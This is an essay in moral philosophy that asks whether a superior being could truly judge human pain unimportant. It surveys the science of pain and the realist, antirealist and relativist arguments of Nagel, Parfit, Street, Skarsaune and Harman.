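# Would a Superior Being Be Right to Say That Our Suffering Does Not Matter?

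## The question, and what the verdict could mean

Most people believe that pain matters morally, in that it is bad and gives others some reason to help. Philosophers disagree about why pain matters, whose pain matters and how much. One way to test their answers is to imagine a being roughly as far above humans in intelligence and power as humans are above mice. The being studies us carefully and concludes that our suffering has no moral importance. Could that conclusion be true? If the being announced it, would we have any reason to accept it?

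This being, the superior judge, knows every physical fact about human beings. It watches a person whose hand a factory press has just crushed. The person screams, drags at the trapped arm and begs for help. The judge could have predicted each scream, but it says that nothing morally important is happening. Nobody can correct it by pointing to the broken bones or the noise, because it already knows about those. If the judge is wrong, it is wrong about what the physical facts amount to, or about something beyond them.

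The idea is old. In Voltaire's satirical tale *Micromegas* (1752), two giants visit Earth. Micromegas, from a planet of the star Sirius, is 120,000 feet tall, and his companion from Saturn is 6,000. The Saturnian sees nobody and decides that the planet is empty. Micromegas replies that the Saturnian's eyes also miss stars that he can see clearly. With a microscope they find a whale, which Micromegas examines patiently without finding any reason to think it has a soul. Then they pick up a ship full of scholars. The Saturnian cannot hear the passengers and will not believe that they talk, because speech would require thought, thought would require something like a soul, and he finds it absurd that creatures so small could have one. Micromegas makes an ear trumpet from a fingernail paring, and the giants hear the passengers speaking French. One passenger, shocked that anyone should doubt his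 soul, measures the Saturnian's height with a surveyor's instrument. Micromegas concludes that one must not judge anything by its apparent size.

The Saturnian made mistakes largely because his senses were weak and he was hasty, but the superior judge has neither fault. The tale also differs from the crushed hand in what the giants look for. The scholars win them over by talking and doing geometry, without having to show that they can be hurt. The whale can't talk or do geometry, and the giants never look at it again, but a creature could fail every test in the story and still be in pain.

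### Nociception, pain and suffering

Several things happen when the press comes down, and people don't usually distinguish them in everyday speech. Damage to the hand sets off specialised nerve cells, which send signals to the spinal cord. From there, other nerves jerk the arm back and raise the heart rate. This detection of and reaction to bodily damage is called nociception, and it need not involve any feeling. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* places its circuitry mainly in the spinal cord, whereas pain requires a working brain. When a surgeon cuts a patient under general anaesthesia, the patient's heart rate and blood pressure rise, but the patient feels no pain. Pain can also occur without nociception, as it does in some people after a stroke. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a 2025 review of the neurobiology, gives the pain that amputees feel in a missing limb as another example.

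Pain, then, is something felt. In its 2020 revision, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that the definition requires a connection with damage but then allows cases that violate this requirement, so a sufferer can truly claim to be in pain while an observer finds none of the required damage. Ordinary usage supports the sufferer's claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* points out that "I feel a sharp pain in the back of my right hand" can be true when nothing is wrong with the hand, so a judge that inspected only the hand could miss the pain.

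People can feel pain without all the suffering that usually comes with it. In *When Pain Isn't Painful* (The Philosophers' Magazine), the philosopher David Bain distinguishes the unpleasantness of a pain from the emotional suffering it tends to cause, such as dread of what the pain means or of its getting worse. Surgeons once treated chronic pain by prefrontal lobotomy, and some patients said afterwards that they still had the pain but it no longer bothered them. They reacted normally to pinpricks. Bain thinks their pains still hurt but they had stopped worrying about them.

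Pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows some strokes and brain tumours, is a stranger case. Erwin Stengel and Paul Schilder described it in 1928. They and later researchers pinched and pricked patients, gave them electric shocks and put their hands in hot and cold water. The patients reported pain, but they did not wince or pull away, and they said it was "nothing". Bain concludes that they felt pain that was not unpleasant, which would mean that feeling pain and minding it are different things. The dispute is partly verbal, because the IASP's definition makes unpleasantness part of pain. Bain's conclusion also depends on taking the reports of a few brain-damaged people at face value, though they had felt ordinary pain before their illness and presumably knew what the word meant.

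Phenomenal consciousness means that there is something it is like, from the inside, to be in a state. The phrase comes from *What is it like to be a bat?* (Nagel, 1974), in which Nagel held that an organism has conscious mental states only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Sentience is narrower. The philosopher Jonathan Birch defines it to include a "capacity to have valenced experiences", as quoted in Tague's (2024) review of his book *The Edge of Sentience*. Valenced experiences are those that feel good or bad. A being that saw colours and heard sounds, but for which nothing ever felt good or bad, would be phenomenally conscious without being sentient in this sense.

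### Four claims the judge might be making

"Nothing morally important is happening" could express any of these:

- Humans do not feel pain.
- Humans feel something, but what they feel lacks the property that makes pain matter.
- Human pain matters, but less than the judge's own interests do.
- What is happening to the human gives the judge no reason to act.

The wider wording of the last claim is better than the usual one, that our pain gives the judge no reason. If we felt no pain, the usual claim would be trivially true, because a pain that does not exist gives nobody a reason. With the wider wording, each of the four claims can be true of a crushed hand while the other three are false.

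People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born unable to feel injury to their bodies. When the press crushes such a person's hand, they feel no pain. If every human were like this, the judge would be right that we do not feel pain. It would be wrong to add that we feel something of the wrong sort, or that our pain matters a little, since there would be no pain. Yet the judge would still have a reason to act, because the person wants to keep the hand and needs a surgeon. Bain notes that people with this condition tend to die young and try hard to avoid injuries they cannot feel.

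Suppose that the person has asymbolia, that Bain is right about the condition, and that unpleasantness is what makes pain matter. The person feels pain, so it is false that humans feel none. But this pain is not unpleasant, so it has no weight at all, and it would be wrong to say that it merely weighs less than the judge's interests. The hand still needs treatment, which is reason enough to act. This is a mild version of the claim, however. The superior judge is looking at a person who screams and begs, and it may hold that even pain a person desperately minds lacks something further that would make it matter. The judge would then have to explain what is missing.

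The claim about lesser weight depends on the notion of moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if there are moral reasons to treat it in certain ways for its own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Some philosophers think that this status comes in degrees. Suppose the judge also has a crushed limb and is in as much pain as the human, but there is only one dose of painkiller. The judge takes it and says it was entitled to, because the same pain counts for more in a being like itself. It admits that the human is in pain and that the pain matters, and it would have seen a reason to give the human a dose if there had been two.

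The judge might also take the dose because it thinks its own pain is worse, either more intense or longer, without claiming any higher status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing a greater harm with a higher status. If a human loses more by dying than a rabbit does, there is a stronger reason to save the human, but this alone does not show that the human has the higher status.

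The remaining claim is about reasons to act. A distant judge might see the accident by light that left Earth a thousand years ago. The person's pain mattered as much as any pain of the judge's own, but the person is long dead and the judge can do nothing. This case shows only that pain can matter without giving the judge a reason to act. The claim is more serious when the judge is standing beside the press and could easily lift it.

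There are two ways such a judge could lack a reason to care about us. The first is that it might conceivably not be a moral agent, despite its intelligence. Philosophers call a being a moral agent if it can act in ways that deserve praise or blame, and a moral patient if others can wrong it. A baby is a patient but not an agent. If the judge is not an agent, its conduct is no more open to blame than a flood. The second is that it might be an agent with no reason to care about us. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argues that telling someone they morally ought to do something implies that they have motivating reasons to do it, and that people get such reasons by implicitly entering into an agreement with others. The judge has made no agreement with us. But on the usual understanding of moral status, the reasons that come with a being's status apply to every moral agent, "human, intelligent Martian,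 etc.," as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. On that understanding, a judge that is a moral agent and concedes that the person has moral status has already conceded a reason to lift the press.

An argument against one of these claims may not refute the others. Proof that the person is in agony would refute a judge who thought that humans feel nothing, but not one who already knew about the agony and saw no reason to care.

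### True for whom?

The verdict also depends on what kind of thing a moral claim is. *Moral realism* (Sayre-McCord, 2005) describes moral realists as holding that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Some accounts of realism add that the facts do not depend on human thought and practice. Because this stronger view is the one that bears on the superior judge, "moral realism" here means that some moral claims are true whatever anyone, however wise, thinks or wants. On this view the judge and the person in the press cannot both be right about whether the pain is bad.

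Moral relativism denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines it as the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. "Polygamy is morally wrong" might then be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Relativists more often apply the standards of the speaker than those of the one whose conduct is in question. If the speaker's standards apply, we can truly say that the judge does wrong to walk away, and the judge can truly say that it does not. If the standards are instead those of the one whose conduct is in question, whether the judge does wrong depends only on the judge's standards, even when we are the ones complaining.

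### Three senses of "authoritative"

Even if the judge makes clear which claim it means, calling its verdict authoritative could mean that the judge can enforce it, that the verdict is good evidence of the truth, or that we are bound to accept it.

Enforcement takes only power. The judge could forbid surgeons to treat the hand and stop any who tried, even if nobody thought the judge had a right to command. Such power is even less than what political philosophers call de facto authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a state has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey it, because many of them think it has a right to command.

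An expert's verdict is evidence because of what the expert knows. When a doctor makes a diagnosis, the patient has a reason to believe it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls someone in the doctor's position a theoretical authority. A doctor reading the X-ray in another country is worth listening to even with no power over the patient and no right to give orders. But evidence can be outweighed, so a patient with good reason to think the X-rays got mixed up should doubt the diagnosis.

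A binding verdict would be harder to escape. In the same entry's terms, practical authorities issue directives that are reasons to act, and most theorists hold that a legitimate directive gives its subjects a reason whatever its content. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues further that such a directive excludes some of the subject's own reasons instead of merely outweighing them. If the verdict bound us in this way, we would have to treat the crushed hand as unimportant even if we had a good argument that it was not. But this kind of authority normally governs conduct. An arbitrator can oblige the loser to pay, but the loser may still think the ruling was wrong. Similarly, a judge with a right to rule might oblige us to act as if our pain did not matter, but it is much less clear that anything except evidence could oblige us to believe it.

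Philosophers can answer the judge in four main ways. If pain is bad no matter who is judging, the verdict is false as long as the person is hurting, however superior the judge is. If each kind of mind has its own moral standards, the verdict may be true by the judge's standards and false by ours, with no further standard to decide between them. Supporters of moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim because a better judge asserts it, without seeing why it is true, would say we should believe the verdict if the judge is wise enough. If our pain matters, but less than the judge's own troubles, the judge is wrong to say the crushed hand does not matter but may still be right to deal with those troubles first.

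## The view that pain is bad whoever is judging

Suppose the judge admits that the person in the press is in agony. Moral realists think that it cannot then say that nothing morally important is happening. Their case goes roughly like this:

- What agony is like gives the person who has it a reason to want it to end.
- That reason does not depend on whose agony it is.
- So anyone who understands what is happening has a reason to want the agony to end, and a judge who denies this is wrong about a fact, however clever it is.

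The conclusion is about wanting because a being can have a reason to want something it can't bring about. The distant judge, which sees the accident too late to help, can still have a reason to wish the pain had been shorter. If a judge beside the press has a reason to want the pain to end, it normally has a reason to lift the press too.

The claim about the sufferer's own reason is the easiest to accept. Someone with a crushed hand has an excellent reason to take a painkiller, even though it does not heal the hand. Some philosophers deny that the unpleasantness of pain is bad in itself, as opposed to bad for what it leads to. Bain (2017) argues against them in *Why Take Painkillers?* It is harder to show that the sufferer's reason gives the judge a reason too.

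### Suffering instead of intelligence

This argument does not depend on how intelligent the sufferer is. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1780), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the classic reason for leaving intelligence out. He asked what could entitle humans to torment animals, and wrote that the French had already seen that black skin was no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor. He thought the number of a creature's legs was no better a reason. He said the question to ask about animals was "Can they suffer?", and not whether they can reason or speak, because a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby.

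The Australian philosopher Peter Singer built a general principle on this in *Animal Liberation* (1975) and later work. Kicking a stone does not harm its interests, because a stone cannot suffer and so has none. A mouse can suffer, so it has an interest in avoiding torment. Singer holds that we should give equal weight to the interests of everyone our actions affect, whatever their species.

The judge may be as far above us as we are above mice, but to Bentham and Singer this is as irrelevant as the number of our legs. If the judge thinks its own pain matters, it has to explain why ours doesn't, and its greater intelligence doesn't explain that. But a judge that thought no pain mattered, including its own, could agree that intelligence makes no difference and still think the crushed hand doesn't matter. To show that such a judge is wrong, realists need an argument that suffering matters at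 all.

### Why someone else's pain is a reason

Nagel argues for this view in *The Limits of Objectivity*, his 1979 lectures, online at The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024). He distinguishes two kinds of reason. If everyone has a reason to pursue their own interests, then something good for Jones and bad for Smith gives Jones a reason to want it and Smith a reason not to. These reasons are agent-relative, because we can't state them in general terms without mentioning the person who has them. If everyone has a reason to want less misery in the world, no matter whose it is, that reason is agent-neutral.

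Pain might then give a reason to nobody, only to the sufferer, or to everyone. Nagel thinks the first is the least plausible. He asks us to look from the outside at someone about to touch a hot stove and try to believe that the person has no reason not to.

Nagel finds it peculiar to say that only the sufferer has a reason to want the pain relieved. On that view, I would have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache, but there would be no reason for me to have one. Nagel also imagines a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, and why the patient groaning in the next bed has a reason to want one too. The man asks how the other patient's pain could give him any reason to want that patient to have a painkiller. Nagel calls the question crazy. The other patient's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and that gives the man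 a reason to want it relieved.

Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, tries to show that it is a short step from seeing that one's own pain is bad to seeing that anyone's is. People in pain want it to stop because of how it feels, without first noticing that it is theirs. Nagel says that he could still grasp how bad his pain was even if he lost all idea of himself as one person among others. The sufferer's attitude is therefore towards the pain itself: "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it." In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he extends the point to other creatures, arguing that we can see by generalising from our own suffering that if an action will make another creature suffer, that counts against doing it.

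Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that Nagel has not shown the awfulness of pain to be agent-neutral. Everyone's pain may be equally awful for the one who has it, but unless that awfulness is agent-neutral, it gives nobody else a reason. Carlson is right that the conclusion does not follow by logic alone. Nagel had already accepted this, saying that he found the claim self-evident and had nothing more certain to support it with. He thinks that someone who denies it is unreasonable but not necessarily inconsistent. The two disagree mainly about which of them has to give an explanation. The point about losing one's sense of self helps Nagel a little, because it suggests that whose pain it is forms no part of what seems bad about it, but it doesn't prove that what seems bad in this way is bad from every point of view.

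Christine Korsgaard rejects the choice between subjective and objective values. She holds that values are intersubjective and depend on the structure of relations between persons. On that view, what the person in the press could ask of the judge seems to depend on how the two are related, and we might have no claim on a judge that stood in no relation to us.

In the lectures, Nagel also answers several defences that a superior judge might offer. The judge might claim to see a cosmic order, beyond our grasp, in which pain is essential and therefore good or at least neutral. Nagel calls this possibility far-fetched because nobody has solved the problem of evil, the puzzle of why a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering.

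The judge might say instead that nothing matters when one looks at the world with enough detachment. Nagel replies that a detached observer must still take account of how things appear to the individuals in the world, just as a physicist forms a picture of the world from appearances. A judge that ignored what the press feels like to the person under it would be discarding evidence. Nagel thinks the badness of pain is just the fact that anyone who can view the world objectively has a reason to want the pain to stop. He denies that badness is a mysterious extra property of pain, so the judge should not expect to find it by examining the hand more closely.

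Finally, disagreement between us and the judge would not show that there is no fact about whether our suffering matters. People also disagreed about whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and Nagel expects disagreement wherever the answer affects strong interests.

### Knowing every fact and still being wrong

The superior judge knows every physical fact and presumably makes no mistakes in logic. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that a desire could be unreasonable only if it involved a false belief or a mistake in reasoning. If Hume was right, perhaps the judge cannot be wrong in what it cares about.

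In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) challenges Hume's view by describing a man who cares about pain and pleasure in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He knows all along that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers it, and that Tuesday is just a name in a conventional calendar. He has no false beliefs, but Parfit still thinks he is irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. In an interview, Parfit (1995) adds that the agony's being worse is a reason not to prefer it.

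Parfit thinks a desire is irrational when its object is in no way worth wanting, and more irrational when the object is worth avoiding. His objection is not that the man's tastes are strange. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and neither group is irrational. He even approves of a wish, borrowed from Nagel, that there should be parsley on the moon.

Concern for others can involve the same mistake. Parfit imagines a man who gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home but won't help victims who live a mile and a quarter away. The extra distance is no reason to refuse help, just as a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to ignore it. A judge that cared about pain only in beings taller than Micromegas would be like this man. But Parfit concedes that someone who cares about nobody else at all, though deplorable, may not be irrational. He leaves open whether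 reason requires us to care about other people's needs. So if we agree with Parfit about the Tuesday case, his examples show that a being could know everything and still care about the wrong things, but not that indifference to humans is a mistake of this kind.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit uses agony to argue against every theory on which a person's reasons come from that person's own desires. As Sobel sets out the argument in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011), we have reasons now to avoid future agony, but a person might have no present desire to avoid it. Desire-based theories therefore can't account for these reasons, the argument concludes, and we should reject those theories. Sobel accepts that we have such reasons, so the dispute is over whether a desire-based theory can explain them. One possible reply is that anyone in agony will desperately want it to stop, and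 that this future desire gives them a reason now. Even if this reply works, it explains only why sufferers have reasons to avoid their own agony, whereas the superior being is judging someone else's.

### Who can fare badly

A judge might grant that the agony is real and unpleasant, but say that humans lack something else that is needed for anything to be good or bad for them. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, argues that consciousness is enough. He asks what makes something a welfare subject, meaning something that can do well or badly at all. Philosophers of welfare usually ask instead what makes a life go better or worse, such as pleasure, knowledge or the satisfaction of desires. Lee's answer is that being a welfare subject just is being phenomenally conscious. He takes this to include anything with the capacity for consciousness, so a person in dreamless sleep still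 qualifies.

Most people think that consciousness has some moral importance. This importance is easy to understand if consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, and Lee argues that weaker theories fail to explain it. We can't explain it by saying that we need consciousness for pleasure and other good things, because we need atoms for most good things too, and nobody thinks that atoms are morally important. Nor can we explain it by saying that every conscious being is a welfare subject, because every exact duplicate of Lee would be one too, and resembling Lee has no moral importance.

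Lee also appeals to most people's belief that nothing can go well or badly for someone who has died. The loss of consciousness explains this whether or not people stop existing when they die. Some philosophers think that a person is identical to a body, which usually still exists after death, and they too can agree that a corpse isn't doing well or badly. Lee adds that it makes sense to ask whether a dog has a life worth living, but not to ask whether a houseplant does or whether you are doing better than McDonald's.

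Some philosophers conclude that plants are welfare subjects because we say that sunlight is good for them. Lee replies that alcohol is bad for a liver in much the same way, and it isn't plausible that livers are welfare subjects. Pointing out that plants are organisms and livers are not would not answer this objection. Lee thinks an artificial intelligence that felt pleasure and pain would have a better claim to being a welfare subject than bacteria do, even though bacteria are organisms and it would not be.

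If Lee is right, a judge that admits the person in the press is conscious has admitted that things can go badly for the person, but not that they are going badly. Lee imagines a being called Zero that can experience only grey, and finds it neither pleasant nor unpleasant. He thinks Zero has a welfare level, which is always zero, just as a photon has an electric charge of zero while the number three has no charge value at all. If humans were like Zero, nothing bad would happen to the person when the press came down. To rule this out, the realist has to add that agony makes a life go worse, which hardly anyone denies.

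Lee assumes without argument that welfare subjects matter morally. Nearly everyone agrees, but the judge may not, and some philosophers doubt that consciousness is special. A judge that could show humans were not conscious could also use Lee's theory to support its view, since a crushed hand would then be no worse for the person than uprooting is for a plant.

### Would pain seem bad even if it weren't?

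All these arguments depend at some point on how obvious it seems that agony is bad. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution would have made agony seem bad to us whether or not it is. Creatures that saw the danger of an act as a reason to do it, or that wanted to harm their offspring, would have left few descendants. People in every culture tend to value their own survival and to think that they owe more to their children than to strangers, as we would expect if natural selection had shaped their values.

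Street claims that we inherit unreflective tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than finished moral opinions. A chimpanzee may have such a feeling towards another that has groomed it. In us, these tendencies influence the opinions we form. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt called upon to kill offspring that were not their own, and females might not have held it against them.

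She then asks how these pressures are related to the moral truths that realists believe in. If they are unrelated, forming moral beliefs has been like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. It might arrive, but only by luck. Careful thought can't correct for this, because we can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, which the same pressures have shaped.

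If there is a relation, the realist will probably say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science. We can't explain why noticing cliffs helped our ancestors without supposing that there were cliffs to fall off. But we can explain why valuing survival helped them just by pointing out that creatures that value survival tend to survive, and this explanation works whether or not survival is really valuable.

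Street adds that any good scientific explanation of our values, Darwinian or not, would raise the same problem for realism. The superior judge's values presumably have causes too, so the judge can't use Street's argument to dismiss our belief that pain is bad while treating its own verdict as the discovery of an independent moral fact.

Street admits that pain is one of the strongest temptations to be a realist, and she discusses it separately. She considers only whether pain gives the sufferer a reason to stop it, because if realism fails there, it will also fail for the claim that other people have a reason to stop it. She asks the realist whether pain, by definition, includes an unreflective urge to be rid of it.

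If being in pain doesn't have to include disliking the sensation, someone could be in pain and enjoy it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to like the sensation. The patient still has a reason to let the leg heal, in order to walk, but it is hard to believe that a sensation the patient enjoys is in itself a reason to end it. The evolutionary objection also applies again. Creatures that enjoyed the feeling of their bones breaking would have left few descendants, so we would think such feelings bad even if they weren't.

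If pain includes the urge to be rid of it, then its badness depends partly on the sufferer's attitude. Street says that accepting this means giving up realism, which she defines as the view that some truths about value are independent of all our evaluative attitudes, including unreflective ones. She still thinks pain is bad, but in her view value came into the world with creatures that valued things. Breaking a bone is bad, on this view, because we take it to be bad and still do after checking that judgement against our other judgements.

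### What the sufferer knows

Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, replies that evolution could give us true beliefs about what is bad without giving us an ability to detect moral truths. Evolution made injuries hurt. If pain is usually bad for whoever feels it, then evolution made injuries bad by making them hurt, and the pain also led us to believe they are bad. That belief would then be true, and not by luck.

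This assumes that pain is usually bad. If it isn't, we are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, and wrong about many other things. But Skarsaune points out that we would be wrong about these things whether or not realism was true, so this is not an objection to realism.

He also thinks that Street conflates several different states in her treatment of pain. Disliking a sensation and feeling an urge to stop it are different from believing that one has a reason to stop it or that it is bad. Pain may well require dislike, but it can't require beliefs about reasons or value, because then animals without concepts could never be in pain. In Skarsaune's view, realists such as Nagel and Parfit need to claim only that the badness of pain is independent of what anyone believes or judges. They never claimed that it was independent of the sufferer's dislike. The person in the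 press hates the pain, and that may be part of what makes it bad, but the judge's opinion of it is not.

Nagel also thinks we can know that pain is bad without a special faculty for detecting moral facts. The experience itself is the evidence, so people in pain do not have to work out that it is bad or be taught it. Pain makes them want it to stop, and in Nagel's view they want this because it is bad. J. L. Mackie argued that we have no reason to believe in values because we do not need them to explain anything. Nagel rejected the demand that values explain what happens in the world, answering that Mackie's argument assumes from the start that there are no truths about reasons.

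Street can reply that natural selection would produce a vivid feeling that pain is bad, so we can't use the feeling to decide between her view and Nagel's. Realists still have to explain how I can learn from a feeling about my own pain what a being that doesn't feel that pain has reason to want. Skarsaune's defence doesn't help with this, because he argues only that the pain is bad for the sufferer. The judge could accept his whole argument and still ask, like the man in the burns ward, what it has to do with the judge.

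Street's view has a different problem. It seems to people in agony that they hate the pain because it is awful, but Street has to say that it is awful at least partly because they hate it. Her example of an antirealist theory also makes each agent's reasons depend on that agent's own attitudes. On such a theory, a judge would make no mistake in ignoring our pain if its attitudes were fully consistent and gave it no reason to care. Street has elsewhere defended coherent eccentrics like this, including the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Many people will find that harder to believe than anything Nagel says. But the realist can't treat their disbelief as decisive, because Street has an evolutionary explanation for it too.

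### A mistaken judge can still act

If the realists are right, a judge that knows about the agony and says it does not matter is wrong. But that does not protect the person whose hand is in the press, because the judge can still act on its false verdict, and there may be no way to argue it out of its mistake. Nagel recalls Hume's example of someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a scratched finger. Nagel thinks this person is unreasonable, "to put it mildly", but concedes that the preference may involve no contradiction.

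Nagel thinks that people who accept that pain is bad for everyone are committed to wanting it to stop. This doesn't apply to a judge that rejects that claim or has no view on it, and whether great intelligence would lead a judge to accept the claim, or to care, is a separate question.

Even a judge that agreed with Nagel might leave the press where it was, because other reasons can outweigh the reason to want the pain to stop. If the judge were holding up a collapsing bridge with people on it, it would have a reason to let go and lift the press, but a stronger reason to keep holding up the bridge.

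## The view that moral standards belong to kinds of mind

Nagel calls the burned man's question crazy, and most people agree with him, but perhaps only because they are human. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that he thought any social animal that became as intelligent as humans would acquire a moral sense, though not necessarily ours. Various animals have some sense of beauty but admire very different things, and he expected right and wrong to vary in the same way. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

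Darwin believed that such a bee would have a real conscience. Some of its impulses would pass quickly and others would last, and after following a passing one, it would look back and feel that it ought to have followed the lasting one. Its conscience would work as ours does, but a worker would feel that she had done wrong by sparing her brother.

The Darwin Correspondence Project records that the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making the brutal behaviour of bees moral. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a more interesting objection, that "a superior bee" would surely want a milder way of keeping down the population of the hive. Darwin doubted this, replying in a later edition that human societies had often dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. They disagreed about how intelligence affects a mind's values, since Sidgwick expected a cleverer bee to be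 kinder and Darwin thought it might not be.

The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse applied the question to extraterrestrials in *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* (1985). A year later, he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson gave a general answer in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*. They complained that philosophers treat the premises of ethics like mathematical propositions, as if they were eternally true and unrelated to human evolution. They argued that these premises are products of a species' genetic history and that there are no moral principles apart from the natures of particular species, so an intelligent alien species might think cannibalism highly moral.

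Biology alone can't establish that moral standards belong to kinds of mind. Evolution might explain why the bees would believe it right to kill their brothers, but a realist can say that the belief would be false and that the bees would be unlucky to have evolved it. To show that no higher standard applies to both bees and humans, a relativist needs an account of what makes a moral claim true. Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street each offer one.

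### What we can say to visitors from space

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Harman compares wrongness with size. A dog may be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without a comparison. Likewise, he thinks it can be wrong of someone to do something only in relation to an agreement.

Harman applies this only to what he calls inner judgements. Someone makes an inner judgement when they say that a person ought or ought not to do something, or that the person was right or wrong to do it. The speaker credits that person with motivating reasons and approves of those reasons. Calling someone evil, a traitor or an enemy does not imply either of these things, so it is not an inner judgement.

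Harman imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and have no concern at all for human life or happiness. They have no reason to avoid an action just because it would injure us. Harman finds it odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. He says the same of a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who has learned since childhood to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. The firm sends him to kill a bank manager. He would laugh at anyone who told him that he ought not to, and only practical considerations, such as the risk of getting caught, might stop him.

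Saying that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews sounds too weak, and Harman thinks this is because we take Hitler to have been beyond the reach of the moral considerations we have in mind. He rejects the explanation that "he ought not to" sounds odd because it is too mild for murder. Suppose someone believes that Stalin dreaded the killing of millions but went ahead in anguish because he expected something even worse otherwise. That person can say without much oddness that Stalin ought not to have done it, although his crimes were enormous too.

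On Harman's view, we can still call the visitors terrible enemies and repel or even destroy them. We can also say that their attacks ought not to be happening, meaning that it is terrible that they are, and even that what they do is wrong. He rejects only the claim that it is wrong *of them* to do it. He also does not deny that some moralities might be objectively better than others.

Harman's argument about inner judgements therefore supports only one of the superior judge's possible claims, which is that what is happening gives the judge no reason to act. It doesn't contradict the person in the press, who can still say that the pain is real and terrible and that it ought to stop.

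Harman goes further in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, where he says that an act is morally right or wrong only in relation to some moral framework, just as two distant events are simultaneous only in relation to a frame of reference. A framework, in his sense, applies only to those who have strong reasons to keep to its demands. *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978) calls the view that different agents can be subject to different ultimate moral demands "normative moral relativism". Ruse and Wilson say roughly the same of different species.

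Harman has tried a version of the space visitors example on his students. He asks them to suppose that Martians land, that our weapons can't hurt them, and that they have no reason to refrain from harming us. He then asks whether it would be wrong of the Martians to harm us. Some students say no. Others say yes, and add that the Martians have a moral reason to refrain. When he reminds them that the Martians have no reason of any kind to refrain, some of these students change their minds. The rest answer that they thought he meant reasons of self-interest, and that they can't see how the Martians could lack a moral reason. Harman concludes that these remaining students are not relativists.

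Nagel would reject Harman's example. If agony gives everyone a reason to want it to end, Harman is asking us to imagine Martians who lack a reason that nobody can lack. Harman admits that he assumes, without argument, that reasons come from the agent's own goals, desires or intentions, and that rationality alone can't supply them. Anyone who rejects this assumption can reject the example too. It may also sound odd to tell the Martians that they ought not to hurt us simply because telling them would do no good. It would be odd to tell a driver who can't hear us that he ought to slow down, but it could still be true that he ought to.

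Harman has separate evidence that morality rests on agreement. Most people think it is much worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. He explains this as the result of tacit bargaining between people of unequal wealth and strength. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, whereas a strong duty to help would mostly benefit the poor and weak, so the rich and strong accept only a limited one. If this is right, the person in the press is in a bad position, because a judge that nobody can hurt has nothing to gain even from the rule against harm.

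Membership in an agreement of this sort doesn't depend on species. The employee of Murder, Incorporated is human but outside the agreement that protects the bank manager, and a visitor from space who shared our intentions would be inside it. For Harman, then, "kinds of mind" have to be groups that share certain motives.

### A coherent mind that makes no mistake

Street's theory makes the standard even more personal. By her definition of constructivism, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. People can therefore be wrong about their reasons through confusion or inconsistency, but not merely because their values are unusual. Street accepts that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula,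 named after the cruel Roman emperor, who had conclusive reasons to torture people for fun.

In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), she defends several such eccentrics, including Parfit's man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays. She advises imagining these characters in detail. We tend to picture someone like ourselves with one baffling gap, so he seems irrational. She thinks that if we fill in the rest of his psychology, he becomes very strange but no longer seems to be making a mistake.

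*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell, 2009) describes two ways Street fills in the case of a man who is indifferent to his pain on future Tuesdays. In one, his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he minds the agony he has arranged. His earlier self plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plot, almost as if somebody else took over his body once a week. What he does might then be wrong in the way that hurting another person is wrong, which is different from being irrational.

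Alternatively, his indifference might last through Tuesday. Street calls this character Indy. Indy stays as calm in pain as a Buddhist monk who has distanced himself from the pain of hot coals, so perhaps he doesn't suffer as other people do. A person like that could sensibly schedule all his operations for Tuesdays.

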